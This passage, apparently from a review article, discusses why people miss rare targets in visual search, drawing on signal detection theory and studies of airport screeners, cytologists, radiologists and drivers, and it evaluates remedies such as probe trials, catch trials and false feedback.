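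People may also match probabilities, answering "present" about as often as targets occur. In *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) hid every item in the display, so people could only guess and learn the prevalence from feedback. Their rate of "present" answers matched the prevalence. At 25% prevalence, matching is right only 62.5% of the time, while always answering "absent" is right 75% of the time. When part of the display was visible, people rarely answered "present" if the target was in the hidden part. "Absent" is the better answer in that case even at 50% prevalence, because seeing no target in the visible part lowers the chance that there is one. Manavalan and colleagues concluded that people combine prevalence with what they see but use a mixture of strategies.

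Perhaps people also misjudge the odds, the costs or how closely non-targets resemble targets. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* discusses this explanation in memory research. It also discusses simpler rules, such as placing the criterion between the strongest and weakest evidence a person expects, regardless of prevalence.

Even with practice, people seem to rely too much on the last few cases. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, had ten people sort tilted ellipses into two categories. In one version, people marked their criterion with a line on the screen. The criterion approached the best position over many trials but kept moving after long training, even though the categories stayed the same within each block. A running average that favoured recent ellipses described most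 people better than ideal learning did. The experiment varied the categories rather than their prevalence, but the same reliance on recent cases could make a criterion drift in a search too. People at work may not know whether their task is stable, which would make this habit wasteful, or changing, which would make it useful.

None of these departures has to add many errors. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) found that simple fixed rules came close to the best possible performance when people searched a display in a single glance. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers made about one extra error per 1,000 displays at 2% prevalence. But total errors are the wrong standard if that extra error is a missed bomb.

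### What the ideal searcher leaves out

Many of the "absent" answers from Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers were not carefully considered, although the comparison with them assumes that all were. Volunteers who had a correction key took back nearly two-thirds of their misses at 2% prevalence, so part of the rise in c must have come from hasty keypresses. Stopping the search early also raises c, and it saves time that the formula for the criterion leaves out.

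The formula for c also requires the two distributions to have equal widths. If evidence from displays with targets is more variable, as it seems to be for X-ray images of baggage, both d′ and the best criterion change. The two ideal rules also treat deciding and stopping as separate problems, although searching for longer gives a person better evidence for the decision.

The stopping rule is hard to test because people can miss a target either by stopping early or by failing to recognise it. In the baggage search by Ishibashi and colleagues, novices missed 6% of weapons at 50% prevalence and 15% at 6% prevalence. If all the misses at 50% prevalence came from stopping early, the ideal rule would predict a 94% miss rate at the lower prevalence, and the novices were searching far more thoroughly than was worthwhile for them. But if only one percentage point came from stopping early and the other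 five from failing to recognise weapons, the rule would predict about 20%, which is close to the observed 15%. Without eye tracking, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

### Whether people respond to what errors cost

If missing rare targets is a response to odds and payoffs, increasing the reward for finding a target or the penalty for missing one should reduce misses. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied both how often it appeared and the payoffs for finding or missing it. People detected fewer targets when these were rare, but higher rewards restored their performance. A model that assumes people maximise their expected reward accurately predicted detection in every condition, and people learned the best strategy quickly.

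Earlier studies had found that people responded to rewards less than they should. Navalpakkam and colleagues attribute this to those studies' assumption that people value ten points ten times as much as one. When they used a non-linear scale of value instead, people's choices looked optimal. That change is reasonable, but it weakens what "optimal" means, because with enough freedom in assigning values, almost any criterion is optimal for somebody. The more convincing result is that a single model predicted behaviour across many combinations of reward and target rarity.

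*Optimal rewarding harvesting in complex visual environments* (2010) extended the finding to searches for several targets under time pressure, in which people combined value and frequency almost ideally. However, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two studies that contradict the 2009 result. In its own experiments, paying more for rarer targets reduced the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence still influenced people more than reward did. Giving prevalence more weight would be irrational only if the rewards were large enough to outweigh the odds.

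People could shift their criterion too little for rarity and still miss far too many rare targets, if they respond even more weakly to costs. For the searcher with a d′ of 2, at 1% prevalence and with a miss costing 99 times as much as a false alarm, rarity should raise the criterion by 2.30 and the cost of a miss should lower it by the same amount. If the searcher makes only three-quarters of the shift for rarity and one-third of the shift for cost, as people roughly did in the task with dots, c ends up at about 0.96 and the miss rate is 48%, compared with 16% if both shifts were complete. This is only an illustration, because the odds in the task with dots were three to one, far from 99 to one.

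### Whose costs count

When screeners flag a harmless bag, they have to open it while the queue grows, but if they miss a weapon, they will probably never find out. A strict criterion and a short search may therefore be quite sensible for the screener. But a miss mainly harms the passengers, who would presumably prefer a more lenient criterion and a longer search.

Patients and medical staff disagree in a similar way. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked both groups how many extra false positives they would accept to find one more bowel cancer with a CT scan. The median professional accepted 1,250, while the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered. The table puts these answers into the formula, using the study's prevalence of 0.2% and, for illustration, a d′ of 2.

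| Costs | Best c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is as bad as a false alarm | 3.11 | 98% | 0.002% |
| Professionals' answers | −0.46 | 7% | 29% |
| Patients' answers | −1.07 | 2% | 53% |

Both groups valued detecting a cancer so highly that the best criterion is lenient, even though only one person in 500 has the disease. By their standards, a reader who only minimised errors would perform very badly.

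However, their answers may not be a good guide to policy. Each false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and participants were told that one in 500 of these perforates the bowel. The patients' answers therefore imply accepting eight or nine perforations to find one more cancer. More than a third of the patients accepted the more sensitive test at every number of false positives offered, which suggests that some were not weighing false positives against cancers at all.

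Real screening programmes use much stricter standards. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) collected 40,829 ratings from 21 Dutch radiologists, who scored how suspicious each mammogram looked during their normal work. Individual radiologists recommended recalling 2.26% of the women for further tests. Raising that rate by one percentage point would find an estimated 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, with about 33 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Lowering it by one point would miss an estimated 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 and avoid about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer missed.

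The radiologists' criterion therefore suits someone who thinks that finding one cancer is worth between 14 and 33 false alarms. Boone and colleagues cite a study in which women would accept 500 false alarms per cancer found. By that standard, the radiologists should recall many more women. But they were working to a national recall target of less than 2.5%, so their strictness may reflect the programme's policy as much as the rarity of cancer.

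Van der Waal and colleagues judged that the current rate seemed to strike the best balance, because the gain in cancers found levels off just beyond it. Identifying the best rate also requires a value for each cancer found, and they acknowledge that the right range is ultimately "a matter of policy". In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (2013), team member Craig Abbey, with Eckstein and Boone, inferred that value by assuming that radiologists already make the best trade-off. The method is useful for comparing imaging systems, but because it assumes that radiologists are rational, it cannot test whether they are.

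Wolfe argues that the effect is a habit that makes sense in ordinary life, where most rare things are not worth looking for, but not at a checkpoint. He says people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it, and that telling oneself that a rare target is important does not help. If so, a screener who misses a gun has not chosen a shorter queue over the passengers' safety. The reward experiments suggest that people have more control than this, at least when each answer earns or loses them something.

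### What would show a true failure

A high miss rate or a high criterion (c) does not show whether searchers are failing or just weigh errors and time differently from the people judging them. An experiment could remove that disagreement by paying people for each kind of outcome, telling them the prevalence and charging them for their time. If they still earned clearly less than their ability allowed, they would be failing by a standard they had accepted. The small shifts in response to points in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues are evidence of this kind, although the task was not a search for rare targets and the stakes were low.

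Some errors are failures however we weigh misses against false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers used the correction key to reverse misses as soon as they had the chance, so those answers were wrong by their own judgment. Answering fast could be defended as rational if it was worth the occasional slip, but not if a brief pause would have prevented the slips with little downside.

A drop in sensitivity is more ambiguous. People who stop searching early are worse at telling displays with targets from empty ones, but they save time. Missing more targets because they are rare would be a clearer failure if it neither reduced false alarms nor saved time. Mind wandering seems to fit that description, since Dewis and colleagues found that it came with more misses, more false alarms and slightly slower "absent" answers. That is a worse result however misses are weighed against false alarms, though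 it is uncertain how much of the low-prevalence effect mind wandering explains.

People can also fail by ignoring odds they know. In the baggage search with symbols, people who saw the symbol for a 50% chance of a weapon still searched longer if weapons were common in the rest of the block. The costs and the odds for that bag were the same either way, so a disagreement about costs cannot explain the difference.

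## Airport screeners, cytologists, radiologists and drivers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or other volunteers, who lost little by missing a target. Professional searchers have months or years of training and know that a miss could kill someone, so they might search for longer or act on weaker evidence, even when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in their pooled analysis. But professionals in an experiment also know that no patient or flight depends on their answers, so the best way to test the effect of real stakes is to measure misses during normal work.

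### Airport screeners

Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013) tested 125 newly trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as part of their final evaluation. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers got feedback on every answer. Threats were rare again in the last block.

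The officers found a larger share of the threats when threats were common, and Wolfe describes the effect as similar to that in untrained volunteers. But the block with common threats always came fourth and was the only one with feedback, so practice and feedback may have improved detection too. They might also explain why the officers' d′ was lower at low prevalence.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 working screeners, with an average of two years in the job, each took an hour-long test twice, several weeks apart. One in eight images contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in two in the other. About half of the screeners started with each version, so that the effect of order could be separated from the effect of prevalence.

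When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms. They also answered faster, and their d′ was higher. Buser considers it implausible that people became both faster and better at telling threats from harmless objects, and concludes that d′ was misleading and the screeners had become stricter about what they called a threat. The slope relating hits to false alarms across the two prevalences was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.89. This is close to the 0.54 that Sterchi and colleagues obtained from confidence ratings, which also suggests a stricter criterion.

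The screeners knew in advance how often threats would appear, but they still adjusted their criterion during the test. From the first 20 minutes to the second, false alarms fell in the session with rarer threats and rose in the session with more common ones. The criterion then stayed steady for the last 20 minutes. So even when professionals know the prevalence, the effect seems to develop fully only after they have some experience of it.

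A threat in one bag out of eight is still extremely common for a checkpoint. Donnelly and colleagues also explain that screeners at work can reject a bag either because they recognise a prohibited item or because its contents overlap too much for them to be sure it is safe, so their decision is more than a choice between "present" and "absent". Rejecting uncertain bags could prevent some misses, but screeners often have only about six seconds for each search and a queue of passengers waiting.

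Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security staff who check identity documents, like novices, had trouble detecting fakes when these were rare. Neither professional experience nor training improved their accuracy.

Outsiders can learn little about the size of the effect at real checkpoints, because much of the evidence is secret. Kudrick and Greene, in *Human Factors Engineering at the Transportation Security Administration*, write that security restrictions prevent them from describing many of the agency's activities. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published only an edited version of its sensitive 2016 report on screener training and testing. The GAO recommended that the TSA collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally, which suggests that even the agency lacked complete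 data.

Peltier and Becker quote a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. The figure comes from undercover tests that the press reported in 2015, in which investigators tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. The tests don't measure the low-prevalence effect, because they included no comparison with a checkpoint where threats were common, and the items could have been missed at the body scanner or in a pat-down, not only by the X-ray operator. Airports also insert fictitious threats into some X-ray images, so screeners see threats more often than they would from real weapons alone.

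### Cytologists

Cytologists look for abnormal cells in samples from patients. In 2011, Karla Evans, Wolfe and colleagues tested two groups of cytologists who worked in cervical cancer screening, one in Boston and one in South Wales. Both groups judged microscope photographs of cells. The Boston group rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the Welsh group also marked where the abnormality was.

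| Share of abnormal photographs missed | 50% prevalence | Low prevalence (2% or 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The groups saw different photographs, so the higher miss rates in South Wales do not mean that the cytologists there were less skilled. Within each group, rarity raised the miss rate by about 14 percentage points. These results were the first evidence that experts show the effect with images from their own field.

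The photographs left out much of the difficulty of the job. A real case can contain many thousands of cells, as Wolfe notes, and a cytologist can stop searching too early. The experiment may therefore understate how much rarity harms a search through a whole slide. However, the cytologists were not deciding whether real patients needed treatment, which could have biased the result in the other direction.

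The result may matter more as vaccination against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, makes serious abnormalities rarer. Cytologists might then miss a larger share of them.

### Known cancers among routine mammograms

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their real work. They took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and records, and slipped them into the screening workload of a large US hospital over nine months. Some of the cancers had been found at screening. Others were on earlier mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal, though the cancer was visible in retrospect.

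Fourteen specialists with five to 30 years of experience took part. They had agreed to be in the study but did not know which cases were inserted, and none reported recognising one. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that the practice read roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms during those nine months. Each inserted case was read by one radiologist. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

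The table gives the published error rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Routine work, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory session, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

There were only 50 cancers, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. The radiologists missed 15 during routine work. If the true miss rate were 12%, they would miss six on average, and at least 15 in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15 cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The pattern was the same when the researchers compared only the six radiologists who took part in both stages.

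It is less clear that prevalence caused the whole difference. In the clinic, a radiologist who flags a healthy woman sends her for more tests, while a false alarm in the laboratory harms nobody. That alone could make radiologists less willing to flag a case at work. Interruptions and a heavy workload could also contribute. Evans and colleagues reply that any other cause would have to make radiologists miss more when they believed they were doing their real job. Motivation seems unlikely to do that, since they should care more about patients they believe are real. But the consequences of a false alarm and the conditions of work could.

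A change of criterion alone also doesn't explain the false alarms well. If the radiologists had kept the d′ of 1.79 from the laboratory and become strict enough to miss 30% of the cancers, they would have flagged only about 10% of the healthy cases. They flagged 20%, which was not statistically significantly lower than the 27% flagged in the laboratory. With only 50 healthy cases, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that they also examined the images less thoroughly or less effectively at work. Stopping sooner or being distracted would have that effect.

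Training may still reduce the effect somewhat. On the z scale used to calculate d′, rarity lowered the hit rate by about 0.4 among the cytologists and 0.65 among the radiologists, compared with about 0.8 among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers and 1.1 among Miyazaki's students. But the tasks and prevalences differed too much to attribute the gap to expertise, and even the experts' miss rates rose by more than half.

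Wolfe suggests that low prevalence could account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening. The miss rate in the clinic was 30%, which is more than double the rate in the laboratory and within the usual estimate of 20–30% for screening. Wolfe's suggestion is a rough guess, because a study radiologist chose the 50 cancers to cover a range of types and difficulty, and Wolfe calls them fairly subtle. The match between the clinic's miss rate and the usual estimate may therefore be a coincidence.

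Few studies of this kind exist because they are hard to run. Evans and colleagues knew of no other study of prevalence that used cases with a known diagnosis under normal working conditions. Ideally, the same radiologists would have read the same cases in the clinic at both high and low prevalence. But if researchers raised the prevalence of cancer in the clinic to even 10%, the radiologists would notice at once. And a laboratory session at a realistic prevalence would take far more mammograms than busy specialists would agree to read. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting cases among those of women already recalled for further tests, who are much more likely to have cancer, although the radiologists' task would be somewhat different.

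### A radiology study that found no effect on accuracy

David Gur and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 2003. They had radiologists read chest X-rays in a laboratory and found that varying the prevalence from 2% to 28% had no significant effect on accuracy.

Their measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To obtain it, readers rate how confident they are that each image shows disease. Researchers then treat each possible rating as a cut-off, calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate it would give, and plot one against the other. The area under the resulting curve is the probability that a randomly chosen image with disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the two distributions of evidence are equally wide, then

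area = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion.

The area under the ROC curve depends on how readers rank the images, not on where they draw the line between "normal" and "abnormal". Suppose a reader rates images from 0 to 100 and recalls every patient rated above 50. If rarity makes the reader lower every rating by ten points, the ranking and the area stay the same. But the reader no longer recalls patients whose images would have scored between 51 and 60, including some who have the disease.

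The area under the ROC curve can therefore stay constant even when misses increase greatly. In a later reanalysis, Gur's group found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a criterion shift. Most other experiments have also found a criterion shift, so this resolves much of the apparent contradiction.

The error rates from the mammography study correspond to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 in the laboratory and 0.83 in the clinic, so radiologists seem to have discriminated less well there, as well as using a stricter criterion. One possible reason for the difference from Gur's result is that his highest prevalence was 14 times his lowest, while the mammography study compared levels about 50 times apart. His lowest level was also several times the prevalence of cancer in breast screening.

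Another explanation is that Gur's readers knew throughout that they were in an experiment. A radiologist who assumes that a test set will contain plenty of disease may examine every image carefully, whatever the true prevalence. Changing the prevalence within the laboratory would then have little effect on how thoroughly radiologists search, but moving from the laboratory to the clinic could have a large effect. If so, radiologists' expectations matter more than the number of disease cases in the test set, and part of the gap between 12% and 30% came from the setting. Neither study can separate these explanations.

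### Tests with too much disease

In a reader study, radiologists interpret a set of cases with known diagnoses so that researchers can measure their accuracy or compare one type of scan with another. Researchers usually include a higher proportion of cases with disease than radiologists see in practice, because at a prevalence of four cancers per 1,000 women, a set with 50 cancers would otherwise need 12,500 mammograms.

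If the low-prevalence effect occurs in the clinic, the hit rate from an enriched set will be higher than the hit rate in practice. The table applies the rates from the mammography study to 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer.

| | Predicted from the laboratory session | At the rates found in routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 35 | 28 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 12 |
| Healthy women flagged | about 2,700 | about 2,000 |

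A hospital that relied on the laboratory session would expect fewer than half the missed cancers it would actually have, and too many false alarms. Both false alarm rates are far above what screening programmes allow, since individual Dutch radiologists recommended recalling only 2.26% of women. Cases chosen for a study can therefore misrepresent routine work in ways other than including too many cancers.

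The area under the ROC curve should predict performance in the clinic better than the hit rate does, because a change of criterion does not affect it. But it will still be too high if radiologists search less thoroughly at work. Comparisons between two kinds of scan are more reliable than absolute miss rates if rarity affects both scans equally. Rarity may affect them differently if one makes cancers stand out and the other requires a long search, and the same doubt applies to tests of readers assisted by AI. An examination for new airport screeners could be misleading in the same way if it contains far more weapons than they will see at a checkpoint.

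A related problem affects reviews of old mammograms, because the reviewer may know that the woman later developed cancer. Prevalence is then effectively 100%, and the reviewer has every reason to keep looking and to take a faint mark seriously. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether reviewers know about the later diagnosis. According to *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's 2024 screening recommendations, 30–50% of the cancers it discusses were already visible on the previous mammogram. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, reports that nearly half of missed cancers are visible in retrospect and calls these errors of perception. But a competent radiologist would not necessarily have found all of them during ordinary screening.

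### Road hazards seen at a glance

Radiologists can look at an image as long as they like, but drivers may have only a moment to notice that the car ahead is braking. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether rarity also causes misses when people get only a glimpse. They used real dashboard-camera videos and defined a hazard as any situation that required an immediate response from the driver, such as a pedestrian or an animal in the road.

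Each clip lasted a third of a second. Clips with a hazard ended just as the driver in the video began to respond, so the driver's braking or swerving could not reveal it. Participants were licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 who watched on their own computers and pressed a key to report whether there was a hazard. In the main experiment, 16 people saw 220 hazards in 440 clips on one day and 20 hazards in 500 clips on another, with feedback after every answer. The table also includes two of the follow-up experiments.

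| Prevalence levels compared | People | Misses at the higher prevalence | Misses at the lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 4% | 16 | 18% | 40% |
| 50% and 4%, with a chance to correct each answer | 16 | 18% | 34% |
| 10% and 1% | 32 | 37% | 57% |

Habitual keypresses explain little of the effect here, because it remained large when people could take back their answers. Early stopping cannot explain it either, because every clip ended automatically. In the main experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards were rare, while d′ did not change significantly. The slope relating hits to false alarms across the two prevalences was about 0.8. This fits a stricter criterion with moderately unequal variances, so there is little sign that people became worse at seeing hazards.

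Practice during the 50% session does not explain people's lower miss rate in that session. They saw 11 times as many hazards in it, but they already missed only 19% of the hazards in the first 40 clips. The estimate for 1% prevalence is less precise because each person saw only five hazards at that level, so one miss changed a person's rate by 20 percentage points.

The drivers' experience did not protect them from the effect, but the experiments cannot show what happens when a mistake could cause a crash. Participants were not steering, and they knew the next clip would appear whatever they answered. They also got feedback that drivers rarely get on the road, and when the researchers withheld it in another experiment, the difference in misses was no longer reliable. On a real road, a driver can usually see a situation develop and slow down while unsure.

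Kosovicheva and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Beanland's group in which people drove a route in a simulator and reported every bus and motorcycle they saw. Drivers took longer to notice motorcycles when motorcycles were rare and buses were common, and they also took longer to notice buses when buses were rare. Unlike the people who watched the clips, these participants were controlling a vehicle, but they were looking for two kinds of vehicle they had been told to report, not for an unexpected danger.

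## What reduces the effect and what does not

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, so researchers have tried changing the search, searchers' incentives and how organisations combine searchers' answers. Some of these changes reduce misses, which helps passengers and patients, without reducing the effect itself. For example, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that Miyazaki's students found more tools when a video camera was recording them, but that rarity still raised their miss rate.

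The usual price is more false alarms, and it rises steeply as targets become rarer. If a remedy raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false alarm rate by ΔF, the number of extra false alarms for each extra target found is

(ΔF / ΔH) × (1 − p) / p

where p is the prevalence. Suppose a remedy raises the hit rate by ten percentage points and the false alarm rate by one. Each extra target then costs a tenth of a false alarm at 50% prevalence, about ten at 1% and about 100 at 0.1%.

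### The experiments of 2007

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), a series of seven experiments. In one, participants got a "speeding ticket" if they answered too quickly. According to Peltier and Becker's *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017), participants slowed down, but their accuracy, criterion and sensitivity did not change. They may have already decided there was no target and waited before saying so.

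The researchers also added decoys to make targets more common overall. People found more of the rare tools when another tool appeared often. But according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that was in only 1%.

The most successful remedy was to insert short bursts in which targets were common. People searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers mixed in ten blocks of 40 bags at 50% prevalence and gave feedback after each bag in those blocks. People's miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for common ones. They also made more false alarms, so d′ stayed about the same. The bursts had apparently kept their criterion where it would be if targets were common.

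If the 400 bags were in addition to the other 1,000, they increased the workload by 40%, which few checkpoints could handle. The bursts would also need to be frequent, because their effect fades over a few dozen trials. Cytologists and newly trained airport screeners also became more willing to report rare targets after a burst, and their d′ rose. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that prevalence and feedback in one block affected people's decisions in the next.

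### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the extra targets would work as well as presenting them in bursts. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in two blocks. Each block had 250 ordinary displays, 10% of them with a T, and students got no feedback on these displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. About half of the students saw these in a single burst, with a T in half of the displays. The others saw them as probe trials scattered through the block, all with a T.

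Students found more of the ordinary Ts in the block with added displays, and the two methods did not differ reliably. They also took slightly longer to answer "absent" (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8). False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered probes would be easier to use at work because they interrupt the searcher only briefly and could show when someone's performance drops.

However, probes help only with the kind of target they contain. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The table shows the change in the hit rate, divided by the standard deviation of that change across students.

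| Share of probes containing the letter | Standardised improvement in finding it |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

The 50% figure looks slightly better than it should because it combines results for both letters, which reduces noise. The 0% figure is more important because students who saw only T probes became no better at finding Os and may have become slightly worse.

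Eye tracking suggested that the probes helped largely by changing where people looked first. In a harder version with 24 letters, 32 students missed 32% of the targets without probes and 24% with them. They looked at about the same number of letters before answering "absent" (16.5 without probes and 16.8 with them), but in a different order. For the first dozen or so fixations, they favoured letters that resembled the more common probe. Without probes, they missed the target without ever looking at it in 17.8% of the displays that contained one. With probes, this fell to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

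A fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether probes need feedback to work. Students found 79% of the frequently probed letters in the block with probes and 71% in the block without them, and this improvement did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because students who got it found more targets overall (75% against 68%). But these averages include the block without probes, so the group with feedback may have contained better searchers.

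Becker and colleagues also suggest that probes improve sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms did not. The improvement in sensitivity is less certain than the rise in hits. In the fourth experiment, the average hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, a change in criterion alone would have raised it to only about 1.5%, or less than one extra false alarm per student. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that increase. A harder search, in which people make more false alarms, would be a better test.

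### Fictitious threats and known cancers

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. Performance data are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the system reduces misses of real weapons.

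The probe experiments suggest that the choice of fictitious threats matters a great deal. If one bag in 50 contains a fictitious threat and the software chooses equally among 40 kinds, each kind appears in one bag in 2,000, which is rarer than nearly every item in Airport Scanner. That rarity might matter less if a fictitious pistol also helps screeners find other guns. The guns and knives in the 2007 bursts differed from those in the ordinary bags, so probes need not match real targets exactly. Nobody has established whether a mixture of weapons would help people find a weapon unlike any in it.

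In mammography, known cancers would have to be extra cases. Raising prevalence from p to q among N ordinary cases takes

N × (q − p) / (1 − q)

additional cases with a target. For 1,000 mammograms of which four show cancer, that is about 107 extra cases to reach 10% prevalence and about 780 to reach 44%.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a way to make time for many added targets. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Weijia Chen and Piers Howe compared this with having one person search each image and use the time saved for "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. Volunteers searched for a faint T, and the catch trials raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the catch trials, as radiologists would have to.

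In the first experiment, the odds were about nine to one that people found more targets with catch trials than with double screening, six to one that they made more false alarms, and only about three to one that d′ was higher. In a second experiment, with fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, but d′ was about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

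Their result is less discouraging for catch trials than it sounds, because they compared catch trials with adding a second searcher, not with one searcher working without help. With only seven pairs of searchers, the estimates are rough. The workload was equal only in the number of images, because people in the first experiment took longer to answer "absent" when there were catch trials.

### Telling people that they miss too much

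False feedback can also make people more lenient without any extra targets. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a tumour the researchers had added. After each block, some volunteers read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. Others read that they were missing about 16%, and a third group got no feedback.

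Volunteers whose feedback made them think they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those given no feedback (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations) and took longer to answer "absent". They made more false alarms (1.3 standard deviations), and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to distinguish cancer from non-cancer, did not reliably change. Praise had no detectable effect. The criticised group rated their own motivation lowest, so they probably missed fewer cancers because they were trying to correct a supposed fault, not because they were more motivated.

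The researchers then told another group that it was making too many misses and too many false alarms. This group made more false alarms than people without feedback, and the fall in misses was too small to distinguish from chance. People may have cared more about missing a cancer than about raising a false alarm, but the experiment did not test that.

In an earlier experiment that also awarded points, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays without one. The result was similar, with people missing fewer targets but making more false alarms. A hospital could hardly give radiologists false feedback about their patients, and the feedback would stop working once they found out it was false. True scores on inserted cases would show people that they miss targets without deceiving them.

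### Making people search more of the display

Although people may miss rare targets because they stop too soon, a delay alone is not enough to fix this in a hard search, as the speeding tickets showed. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided the items in a display between two places or two moments so that people had less to search at a time, but the effect remained.

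Peltier and Becker tried showing people where they had already looked. In their first experiment, students searched for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded scenes covered by a grey layer. An eye tracker cleared each region when the student looked at it, so the remaining grey showed where they had not looked. In further experiments, the researchers greyed out regions after people had looked at them, or cleared the picture automatically from top to bottom. Targets were present in 10% of the displays.

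| Search and type of feedback | Misses without feedback | Misses with feedback | False alarms without feedback | False alarms with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, regions clear when looked at | 35% | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| Waldo, regions turn grey afterwards | 34% | 47% | 9% | 10% |
| Waldo, regions clear automatically | 29% | 41% | 22% | 27% |
| T among Ls, regions turn grey afterwards | 65% | 68% | 2% | 3% |
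| T among Ls, regions clear when looked at | 65% | 63% | 2% | 6% |

Only the first version of the gaze feedback helped people find Waldo, and the same method did not reliably help them find a T. Two other versions made searches worse. Students returned to 13% of regions that turned grey after a look, compared with 30% when regions did not turn grey. One look at a region may not be enough to find Waldo in a crowded scene, so where people have looked is a poor guide to what they have examined. Peltier and Becker came to suspect that the first result was a fluke, and another group also found no benefit from gaze feedback that year.

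Another approach reduces the need for viewers to move their eyes around an image. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, cut Waldo scenes into 16 pieces and showed each piece in the centre of the screen for 150 milliseconds. Other trials showed the whole scene for the same total time, 2.4 seconds. In the first Waldo experiment, the hit rate rose from 50% with whole scenes to 65% with pieces, and d′ rose from 1.05 to 1.40. The false alarm rate also rose, from 10% to 17%.

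The advantage seems to come from wasting less time on eye movements. When the pieces appeared in different parts of the screen, so that people had to move their eyes to each one, the hit rate fell below that for whole scenes. It recovered when a cross showed where the next piece would appear and people had a moment to look there first.

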